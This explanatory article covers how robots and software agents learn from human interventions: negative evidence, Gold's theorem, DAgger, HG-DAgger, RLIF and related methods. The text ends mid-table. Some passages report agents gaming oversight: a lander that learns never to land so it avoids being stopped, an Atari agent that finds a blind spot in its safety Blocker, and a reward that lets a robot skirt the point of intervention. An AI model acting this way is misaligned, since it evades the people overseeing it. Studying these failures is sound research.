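# What agents can learn from occasional human interventions and corrections

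## What is negative evidence, and why does an intervention count as it?

Negative evidence is information that some behaviour is not acceptable. The term is common in the study of how children learn to speak. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) defines it as information about which possible sentences do not belong to the language. Positive evidence, by contrast, consists of examples of acceptable behaviour, such as the grammatical sentences a child hears or a demonstration of a task done properly.

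Machines that work under human supervision can receive both positive and negative evidence. A person overseeing a robot or software agent mostly lets it run, but occasionally takes the controls, presses a stop button or rewrites part of its output. An intervention is any unrequested act of this kind that interrupts or changes what the agent does. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built learning methods that treat interventions as negative evidence.

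A small delivery robot can illustrate the terms used here. It carries parcels along a pavement while a person watches, holding a remote control. The robot's state is its situation at a given instant, including its position, its speed, its distance from the kerb and who is walking nearby. Its action is what it does next, such as taking a steering angle and a speed. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In a demonstration, the person drives the route by remote control while the robot records the action taken in each state, and engineers can train a first policy to imitate those records. The forbidden region is the set of combinations of state and action that the person would not accept, and its edge is the boundary. The region is defined by combinations because standing close to the kerb may be harmless even when turning towards the road from the same spot is not.

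### What good examples leave open

Suppose the person drives ten routes and never comes closer to the kerb than 60 centimetres. The boundary could lie at 59 centimetres, at 20, or at the kerb itself, since the person may have had no reason to go closer. A later demonstration at 40 centimetres would show that the robot's guess is too strict, but no demonstration can show that it is too lax, because every acceptable drive also fits inside a region that is too large.

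Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted how many forbidden regions remain possible after safe demonstrations in a toy example. The example is a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle that the learner does not know about. Each of the 25 cells may initially be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2^25 possible forbidden regions, about 34 million. One safe path cuts these to 262,144, and four cut them to 256, or 2^8, because eight cells remain that no path has crossed. More safe paths could show that some of these eight cells are allowed, but could never show that any of them is forbidden.

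E. Mark Gold proved a general version of this difficulty in 1967. He treated a language as a set of sentences. His learner receives an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language appears at least once, in any order, no sentence from outside it ever appears, and nobody tells the learner whether a guess was right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps to a single correct guess. As Scholz formulates the result in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, no class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language is learnable in this way. The reason is the same as in the kerb example. After any finite number of sentences from the infinite language, a finite language containing only those sentences fits them equally well. If the learner settles on the infinite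 language when the true one is finite, no later sentence will reveal the error, but if it always guesses the finite language, it will never identify the infinite one when that is the true language.

Every countable class of languages becomes learnable if the stream contains every possible sentence, each labeled "in" or "out", a classical result restated in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Gold required the learner to be computable, and for such learners the gain from labels is slightly smaller but still very large.

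Gold's theorem does not make learning from good examples hopeless. His standard requires success on every ordering of the data and an exact match at the end, but sets no time limit. A child has only a few years, but learns from ordinary conversation and needs only a grammar close to that of the neighbours. Johnson argues that success by one standard implies nothing about success by the other. He compares the theorem to Gödel's, which means that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but does not stop calculators from being useful. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, answered the pessimistic reading of Gold with positive results. Clark and Lappin (2013) hold that the amount of computation needed to learn a language is a more serious obstacle than any information missing from the examples.

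Some classes are learnable from positive evidence alone, even by Gold's standard. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible exactly when each language in the class has a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller language in the class also contains. If the delivery robot had only two candidate boundaries, 60 centimetres and 20, it could assume 60 until it saw a demonstration that went closer. Restricting the candidates to these two in advance makes negative evidence unnecessary.

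Such successes can be brittle, however. Suppose exactly one address on an endless list is off limits. A robot that eventually sees a delivery to every permitted address can work out which one is missing. But if a single demonstration may have been a mistake, a record that includes every address fits every candidate equally well. Li and colleagues use a case like this to show that no learner can succeed. One reliable correction telling the robot not to deliver to the forbidden address would be enough to identify it.

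Whether positive evidence is enough also depends on the learner's task. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner that only has to produce new acceptable examples, without identifying the language, can succeed from positive evidence alone for every countable class of infinite languages. Judging someone else's output is harder. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that must decide whether a language model produces false statements. They proved that with only true statements to learn from, this is exactly as hard as Gold's task of identifying the language, and so impossible for most collections of languages. With labelled falsehoods, it becomes possible for every countable collection. They add that the results carry over to randomly generated data, so the difficulty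 doesn't come from a perverse ordering of the examples. This suggests, roughly, that the robot can do a lot by staying well within what the person has shown it, but needs negative evidence, or some strong assumption in its place, to judge a short cut that nobody has demonstrated.

Chou and colleagues make such an assumption. They assume that the demonstrator follows the shortest permitted path, so any shorter path the robot could have taken must cross forbidden ground. Adding these inferred bad paths to the four good ones reduces the 256 candidates to 3. The method can't distinguish between those three, because no shorter path runs through just one of the two doubtful cells. It also depends on the demonstrator being efficient. If a person wandered for no reason, a strict reading would mark safe pavement as forbidden. For human drivers in a simulator, the researchers therefore relaxed the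 rule and counted a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than nine tenths of the demonstrated path's. Their error was higher there than in any of their other experiments. With an intervention, the learner doesn't have to guess how efficient the person is, because the person is reacting to something the robot did.

### The parts of an intervention

The trained robot begins to drift towards the kerb. The person takes over, steers it back to the middle of the pavement and lets go. This intervention has three parts: the robot's behaviour before the person takes over, the moment the person takes over, and what the person does next.

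Most of the behaviour before the takeover was presumably acceptable, since the person watched it and let it pass, but the last stretch is suspect. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, similarly label the early part of a supervised run "good enough", the final portion before the takeover bad, and the person's own actions as ones to imitate. They can also label the start of the person's control as bad, since even a good driver who has just taken over starts in a bad state. A study of driver assistance, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), describes the same scheme, with the bad states running from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control.

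The moment is where the negative evidence comes from, and it takes an argument to see why. Robots have commonly treated a human push as a disturbance. Researchers writing on Robohub give the example of a robot that is about to spill a drink: someone grabs its arm, lets go, and the robot carries on spilling. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain what such a robot misses. A person with a stop button always has two options, to press it or to do nothing. Pressing leads to one course of events, in which the robot does what it has done so far and then stands still. Doing nothing leads to another, in which the robot carries out its plan. If r stands for how much the person values a course of events, then a press tells the robot that

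r(halt now) ≥ r(carry on).

People are not perfectly consistent, so the authors replace the inequality with a probability:

P(stop) = exp(β · r(halt now)) / (exp(β · r(halt now)) + exp(β · r(carry on))).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is large, a press is nearly proof that carrying on would have been worse, and when β = 0 it carries no information. A press ranks the robot's plan below standing still but doesn't show how bad the plan was. Taken literally, the formula wrongly predicts that a person who saw no difference between the two outcomes would press the button half the time. Real supervisors leave the button alone in that case, because pressing it takes effort and interrupts the work. A press is therefore, if anything, stronger evidence than the formula implies, at least when the person has understood the situation.

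The person's next actions are mostly positive evidence. By steering back to the middle of the pavement, the person demonstrates how to recover from the kind of state in which the robot went wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) makes a similar observation about robot arms. People tend to step in when the arm has trouble entering a tight phase of the task and hand back control once it is through, so their interventions indicate both where the difficulty lies and how to get past it.

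A learner that knows only when its supervisor intervened can avoid further interventions without doing the job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never coming down, and a method that optimised only for avoiding interventions learned never to come down.

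Interventions differ in which parts they supply. The table includes the recast, in which an adult repeats what a child said in corrected form while keeping its meaning. For example, a child says "he goed home" and the adult replies "yes, he went home". A recast is not strictly an intervention, because it does not stop or change what the child said, but it can be broken into parts in the same way.

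| | Behaviour before | Moment | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The agent's run up to the handover | Yes, the instant control passes | Acts in the agent's place, often for some time |
| Stop | The agent's run up to the halt | Yes, the instant of the halt | Nothing that shows a better action |
| Edit | The text or code as the agent left it | Weak: the person often edits after the agent has finished, so the place of the change has to stand in for it | Supplies a corrected version |
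| Recast | The child's utterance | Just after the whole utterance, not at the faulty word | Supplies a corrected version, without announcing that it is a correction |

A recast therefore looks richer than a stop, although whether children take it as a correction at all is a matter of dispute.

### Why the evidence is sparse

Even a careful supervisor produces little negative evidence, because they rarely step in. Spencer and colleagues report that their learner picked up collision avoidance from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. By contrast, DAgger, a standard imitation method, requires the expert to give the right action for every state the learner visits.

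The evidence also comes only from situations the agent reaches. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators watch a fleet of 96 robots and take over when correction is needed, so the corrections start from states that the current policy has reached. If the delivery robot never comes to a flight of steps, its supervisor never has a reason to stop it from driving down them. Gold's labelled stream, by contrast, eventually includes every possible sentence with its label. The encouraging theorems about negative evidence assume that kind of coverage, which a log of interventions lacks.

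Spencer and colleagues note that the expert has to intervene less and less as the learner improves. This makes the evidence even scarcer. Once a robot has learned to keep 60 centimetres from the kerb, the person stops taking over there, and the robot gets no further information about whether 30 would have been acceptable. The only remaining evidence is supervised behaviour in which the person could have intervened and did not, which is ambiguous when the person may have looked away.

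Because interventions are rare, it matters how precisely each one locates the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. When a human takes over near the kerb, the agent can infer that something in its recent behaviour was unacceptable. The problem might have been the distance, the speed, the angle of approach, or a pushchair coming the other way, and each explanation implies a different forbidden region.

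The timing of an intervention also distorts what a learner can infer from it. People need time to react, and the robot keeps moving during this reaction delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) builds a training method around this lag. People also leave a caution margin, stepping in before anything has gone wrong, at a distance they find comfortable. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found in a remote supervision experiment that novices intervened significantly earlier than experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to the point of failure. A learner that treats the moment of intervention as the boundary itself will draw the forbidden region too small when the person is slow and too large when the person is nervous.

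## How does an agent learn by copying what people do when they take over?

An agent can learn from a takeover most directly by treating the person's actions as another demonstration and training its policy to reproduce them. This approach was first developed to fix a weakness of ordinary demonstrations, and that weakness explains much of its design.

### Copying demonstrations

The delivery robot got its first policy through behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Engineers adjust the policy until its actions in the recorded states match the person's as closely as possible. The match is never perfect, and the policy is reliable only in states that resemble the recorded ones.

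But the robot's own actions determine which states it reaches next. If it steers slightly wrong and ends up 30 centimetres from the kerb, where the person never drove, it has no record of what to do there. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and may lead to a state even less like the recorded ones.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy π differs from the person's policy π* with probability ε in the states that the person visits. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

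J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps left to go wrong afterwards. The agent's extra loss compared with the person, often called regret, can therefore quadruple when the task doubles in length. The bound is tight, since losses do grow this fast on some problems. A robot arm that acts 20 times a second takes 600 steps in half a minute. With one error in 10,000 steps, it would make 0.06 mistakes on average if it always stayed in states the person visits, but the bound, T²ε, is 36.

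### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's actions in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy runs, and the computer records every state it reaches, good or bad.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
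4. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer finally keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In an optional variant, the machine carries out either the expert's action or the learner's at each step, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing the expert's action decreases from round to round.

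To see why regret now grows only linearly, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step makes a difference only if its action there differs from the expert's. This happens with probability ε, now measured in states that the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Each extra step then adds at most uε on average, and T steps give

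J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

DAgger's guarantee has this form, plus a constant, for the best of the policies it produces. The value of u is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, and the bound then grows quadratically again. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, such as driving off a high kerb, and these are the ones a supervisor most wants to prevent.

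The guarantee also depends on the value of ε, which now covers unusual states where the right action may be hard to learn. If no available policy can match the expert in those states, the guarantee is worth little. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that the improved bounds depend on whether a policy can achieve low error in the visited states, and don't by themselves promise good performance from limited data.

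### Why people label badly when they are not in control

DAgger demands a lot of the expert. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* points out that a 30-second run of the arm described above would need 600 labels, and that the expert would have to estimate the correct movement for each one afterward.

Labelling during the run is not much easier. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that people steer by watching how the machine responds and adjusting. If the learner is driving and the person's wheel is connected only to a recorder, the car never responds to the person. If a coin toss decides who controls the car at each moment, it responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. People adapt to such a machine and tend to overcorrect, as pilots do when their corrections make an aircraft oscillate. The labels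 then record how someone drives a car that responds strangely, and a policy that copies them learns the same habits. Both methods also give a half-trained policy partial or complete control of a real car.

### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues' answer, human-gated DAgger, gave the person the switch. The policy drives until the person judges that it has left the set of states they consider safe, which the paper calls the permitted set. The person then takes over, has sole control until the car is back in a safe state, and returns control. Writing g = 1 while the person drives and g = 0 otherwise, the action sent to the car is

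g × (the person's action) + (1 − g) × (the policy's action).

The computer records state-action pairs only while the person is in control (g = 1). After each round, the engineer adds these pairs to a dataset that began with ordinary demonstrations, then retrains the policy on the whole dataset.

The method also made an early attempt to read a boundary off interventions. The policy is an ensemble, meaning a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. They tend to agree in states that the training data cover well and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues summarise the disagreement in a number they call doubt. If v₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and v₂ that of the proposed speeds, then

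doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

Each time the person takes over, the computer records the doubt at that moment. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of these records, because the latest takeovers happened under the policies most like the final one. Every state with doubt no greater than τ counts as permitted.

In the simulated experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road, each in a randomly chosen lane. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions, and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On eight test layouts, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay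 had begun to make the expert's labels less accurate, but they did not test this separately.

They also started the trained policy from similar states with doubt above or below the threshold τ, all at low speed and close to an obstacle. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from states below τ, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures from states above it.

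The experiment with a real car used simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while a second driver, who could see the obstacles on a display, used an extra steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button returned it. On five test layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21.1% closer to human steering than DAgger's, by a measure of the distance between distributions. The collision and departure counts are small, and the reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. A car that averages one collision per kilometre would still complete a kilometre without a collision more than a third of the time. Kelly and colleagues present the result only as a reason for further tests.

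The threshold helps predict where the policy will drive badly, but it measures the policy's uncertainty, not the person's standard. Doubt is low wherever the networks agree, even on an action the person would never accept, and high in unfamiliar states, even acceptable ones. Retraining on the person's recoveries lowers doubt in those states, so the estimated safe region can change even when the person's view of what is safe hasn't. Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers used to compute it normally happened at lower doubt, so the threshold counts those states as permitted even though the person stepped in.

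The tests can't settle this question either. Besides measuring crash rates, Kelly and colleagues compared the low-doubt area with the free road on 40 random layouts and found that τ was close to the best possible threshold. This shows that the low-doubt area agrees with where the obstacles are, but a supervisor who wanted a metre of clearance around each parked car would have a different boundary.

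### Reweighting the data and letting the robot choose

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did before the person took over. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* warns that a policy retrained without its own earlier actions may change its behaviour everywhere and start making new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. The paper's method, Intervention Weighted Regression, stores the person's actions and the robot's separately and samples equally from each during training. The person's rare actions therefore carry as much weight as the robot's plentiful ones, while the robot's own actions keep the new policy close to the old one.

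They tested it on two simulated tasks for a robot arm: threading a rod through a ring, and loading a coffee machine. People watched over the internet and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. Every method received roughly the same number of human actions. One operator supplied the threading data and three supplied the coffee data. The final success rates were:

| | Threading | Coffee machine |
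|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from how the method used the data. Intervention Weighted Regression reached 87.3% and 85.6% when applied to the data HG-DAgger collected. Pooling all the data without the equal weighting gave only 74.7% on threading.

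Human-gated methods need someone to watch all the time. In robot-gated methods, the robot's software uses a rule to determine when to call for help. Earlier versions used a single signal, such as disagreement within an ensemble or the predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that neither signal is enough on its own. A robot arm may be in a familiar place where the task requires great precision, and a large difference from the person's action may be harmless when the arm is moving through empty space.

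ThriftyDAgger uses two tests to decide when to ask a human supervisor for help. The novelty test measures the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies. The risk test uses a separate network to estimate the probability of completing the task from the current state, discounted so that later success counts for less, and defines risk as one minus that estimate. The supervisor takes control if either value exceeds its threshold. The policy resumes control only when its actions are close to the supervisor's again and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The supervisor chooses a budget, for example help at 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold for requesting help so that 1% of the states visited so far have values above it.

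In a simulated task of placing a ring over a cylinder, the resulting policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, against 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavioural cloning. Removing either test reduced the score to 49. The comparison with HG-DAgger isn't quite even, because ThriftyDAgger's supervisor supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode and HG-DAgger's about 20. When a physical robot routed a cable, the two methods received similar amounts of help and their scores were much closer, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10. The stronger case for robot-gating is that it saves the supervisor's time. Ten volunteers each oversaw three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average while the volunteers also played a memory game. With HG-DAgger, the robots completed 5.1, even though the volunteers did nothing but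 watch them.

The drawback of robot-gating is that a takeover doesn't mean the person objected to anything, because the robot called for help. The person then gives a demonstration from a difficult state, and the timing of the handover reflects the robot's thresholds. Researchers are still refining the approach. For example, *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold after each takeover.

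### Takeovers in today's large robot policies

People now correct much larger policies. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, trained one with 6.6 billion parameters on about 5,000 hours of two-armed demonstrations, then improved its clothes folding with an almost unchanged version of HG-DAgger's procedure. An operator takes over when the robot is in an "unsafe, unstable, or clearly suboptimal state", the computer stores only the operator's actions, and retraining uses all the data collected so far. The researchers treat a falling rate of takeovers as a sign that further rounds are becoming unnecessary.

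Other methods combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which the policy also improves by trial and reward. In *π*0.6* (2025), people correct a robot's larger mistakes, while the robot refines the details through its own practice. On tasks including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, the combination roughly halved failures and more than doubled the rate of work on some of the harder tasks.

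*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has operators who take over first return the robot to a familiar earlier state, then complete the current part of the task, after which the episode ends. Operators usually continue the task from wherever the robot went wrong. The reasoning is that going back takes less precision than a step like getting a hanger into a shirt collar, because the robot can return to any of many familiar positions. A policy that can reliably go back can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the robot succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

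The policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials after 5 hours of data. An earlier system from another group needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75%. The robots and set-ups were similar but not identical, so the comparison within Hu and colleagues' own laboratory is more reliable. In that comparison, RaC needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations and also outperformed HG-DAgger. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues examined what operators do when nobody tells them to go back first. Returning to an earlier state made up roughly a tenth to a quarter of the operators' recorded actions, and the share fell in later rounds.

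*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy running while a person corrects it. When control passes abruptly from the policy to a person, the force on the object jumps, and the recording captures unintended movements while the person adjusts. In this system, the person instead pushes on a handle attached to the arm, and the computer records the difference between the policy's planned movement and the actual one. A small additional network learns to predict this difference and the contact force. The system adds the network's output to that of the original policy, which stays fixed.

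The experiments used 50 correction episodes for each of two tasks and 20 trials of each resulting policy. Success rose from 40% to 100% at flipping books upright on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt over two pulleys. The same network trained on ordinary takeovers scored 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 lower on the belt. Retraining the original policy on the old and new data together changed little, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse. Some of the improvement came from force sensing, which the original policy lacked. The best version without it scored 45 points lower on the books and 20 lower on the belt.

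Two other recent systems move further from copying a takeover. In *SteerUMI* (2026), people use handheld devices to demonstrate corrections for a policy's weaknesses without running the robot, so there is no takeover. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections to limit what reinforcement learning may change. It predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement, and keeps the policy close to that prediction only in directions where people's corrections are consistent. BEE still depends on the person showing a better action. Its average success rate was 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement-learning methods.

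### The behaviour before the takeover

Copying doesn't use the fact that the person objected to something. HG-DAgger and DeMaVLA delete the robot's actions from before the takeover, and RaC keeps the robot's actions only from runs that succeeded without help. ThriftyDAgger uses the robot's actions to estimate the risk of failing the task, but not to train the policy. Intervention Weighted Regression trains the policy to copy them. Compliant Residual DAgger labels every uncorrected moment as needing no correction, including those just before the person pushed.

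In Xu and colleagues' book task, training improved when they sampled more heavily from the short period after each correction began. When they also sampled more heavily from the period just before each correction, the success rate fell, because those samples are "mostly negative data". Behavioural cloning can't learn from such data because its training objective measures how far the policy's action is from a target action, and a bad action with no better one beside it provides no target.

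Suppose the delivery robot drifts from 60 centimetres to 15 centimetres from the kerb before the person takes over and steers it back. HG-DAgger stores only the person's steering. The new policy learns what to do at 15 centimetres, but it may not learn to avoid drifting there. The stored data may also mislead a learner that tries to work out how close to the kerb is acceptable. If the recovery is added to the other demonstrations without being marked as a takeover, the learner sees a person driving 15 centimetres from the kerb and could conclude that this distance is acceptable.

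## Can the decision to intervene teach an agent without the correcting action?

Methods that copy what a person does after taking control depend on how well that person acts. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) observes that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to step in, but a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid getting into that position.

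People's corrections seem to be least reliable where the task is hardest. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared 20 human demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a decorative knot. The operators acted consistently when picking up the knot but not in states that needed high precision. Operators also tend to take over in those states, so many corrections probably come from people who are unsure what to do.

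Unlike behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning can use an objection that comes without a better action. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total future reward. A network usually estimates this total, called the value, for each state and action. A penalty lowers the value of the actions that led to it, even if nobody has shown the agent an alternative.

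### Blocks and disengagements

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents learn three Atari games and block every action about to cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers chose for each game. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. When the person blocked an action, they substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

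After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked that action. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of training. In Pong it always substituted the same action, "up", so it only had to predict when to intervene.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but an earlier version had failed. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. After 16 million frames it found a place along the top of the screen where the Blocker did not detect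 the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths twentyfold.

They also found that the penalty was not enough without the block. Agents that received large penalties but could still carry out the action went on causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the cause appears to have been forgetting. An agent that was still learning attempted about one catastrophe in every 80 episodes, but it attempted none when the researchers froze its policy and had it always choose its most probable action. Once penalties become rare, further training can overwrite what the agent learned from them. Any method that learns from interventions faces this problem, because an agent receives fewer interventions as it improves.

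Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula. If t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, the total time is

C = t × ρ × N.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because a new agent makes mistakes often. After the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples from it would have taken 110 days. Researchers are still trying to relieve the person of this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside the policy to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and keeps a person in reserve for safety.

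*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) tested the idea on real pavements. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot and disengaged its autonomy whenever it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put the robot back on the pavement. The data covered 17.4 kilometres and six hours and included 1,926 disengagements, an average of one every nine metres.

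Kahn and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of a disengagement at each step of a planned sequence of steering commands, given the current camera image. Half of the sequences in each training batch ended in a disengagement, because the network would otherwise have seen few of them. While driving, the robot compared thousands of possible plans, took the first step of the one with the least predicted disengagement, and then planned again. The network was never trained to copy the person's steering after a disengagement.

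On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy cloned from the same data averaged 13.4 metres. The researchers trained the cloned policy without the last two metres before each disengagement, where most of the negative evidence lies. After further training on data from another 1.3-kilometre stretch, the robot's average there rose from 101 to 218 metres, though some of this gain may come from familiarity with the place.

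Their third method was an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. It averaged only 2 metres. Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce the algorithm exactly, so this result is weak evidence of how good the algorithm is, but it does show that an unsuitable learner can fail even with a usable signal. Their set-up also made the problem easier in one respect, because the robot chose only its heading and so could not avoid disengagements by standing still.

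### RLIF

Luo and colleagues used the same reward with a stronger learning algorithm and ordinary takeovers. Their method, RLIF, works as follows:

1. The policy runs while a person watches. The person may take over at any time, act for a few steps and let go.
2. The computer records every step, whoever was in control.
3. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
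4. A standard off-policy algorithm retrains the policy on all the data, and the cycle repeats.

An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that the current policy would not choose, such as the person's actions or those of earlier policies. RLIF therefore uses the behaviour before the takeover, which HG-DAgger discards. It also uses the person's actions as data, but doesn't train the policy to imitate them. Steps without an intervention get a neutral reward of 0, whereas Expert Intervention Learning treats them as a sign of the person's approval.

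The −1 falls on a single step, but the value estimates also reflect it at earlier steps. Suppose that, under the delivery robot's present policy, a turn towards the kerb always leads to a takeover, with the penalty nine steps after the turn. If each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.99 (the discount factor), the turn has a value of −0.99⁹, or about −0.91, while driving straight on has a value of 0. The robot can therefore learn not to start the drift, although the person objected only at the end of it. If it learns instead to steer back just in time, the early drift no longer leads to a takeover and its value returns to 0. A robot that repeatedly approaches the kerb and turns away just before the person would step in therefore receives the same reward as one that stays in the middle of the pavement.

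For most of their experiments, Luo and colleagues used a simulated supervisor with two separate abilities. An expert policy supplies the actions during a takeover. A value estimate Q, which may come from a much better policy, judges the agent. In state s,

P(intervene) = β if Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

The tolerance δ is how much worse the agent's action may be before the supervisor objects. When β is about 0.95, the supervisor misses about 5% of the bad steps and interrupts about 5% of the good ones. These false alarms add noise, but they are equally likely after any good action, so they don't favour one good action over another. As long as β is above one half, an agent minimizes interventions by choosing actions the supervisor accepts.

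The paper turns this reasoning into a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. Call that the policy's shortfall. Then

shortfall of RLIF ≤ the smaller of (judge's shortfall, expert's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ).

The judge's shortfall is that of the policy behind the value estimate, and the expert's is that of the policy that acts during takeovers. The last term covers errors that the supervisor lets pass. It is the product of the largest such error δ, the rate ε at which the agent's actions differ from the supervisor's, and 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter (100 when the discount γ is 0.99). The first term of the corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the expert's shortfall. A supervisor who judges well but acts clumsily can therefore, in principle, train a better policy with RLIF than with DAgger.

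The bound assumes that the algorithm finds a policy with the fewest possible interventions, which real training may not do. The proof also assumes a more demanding supervisor than the simulations use, one that intervenes when the agent does clearly worse than the good policy behind the supervisor's judgement would have done. The simulated supervisor compares the agent's action with the weak expert's, so an agent that copied the weak expert perfectly would trigger only false alarms. The theorem therefore does not explain why agents in the simulations surpassed their weak experts.

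### What the timing contributes

They did surpass them, often by a wide margin. The simulated tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Luo and colleagues varied the training data to produce experts of different quality, and scaled the scores so that a good reference policy scores 100. They compared the supervisor described above with one that took over at random moments. All methods started from the same small sets of demonstrations.

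| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
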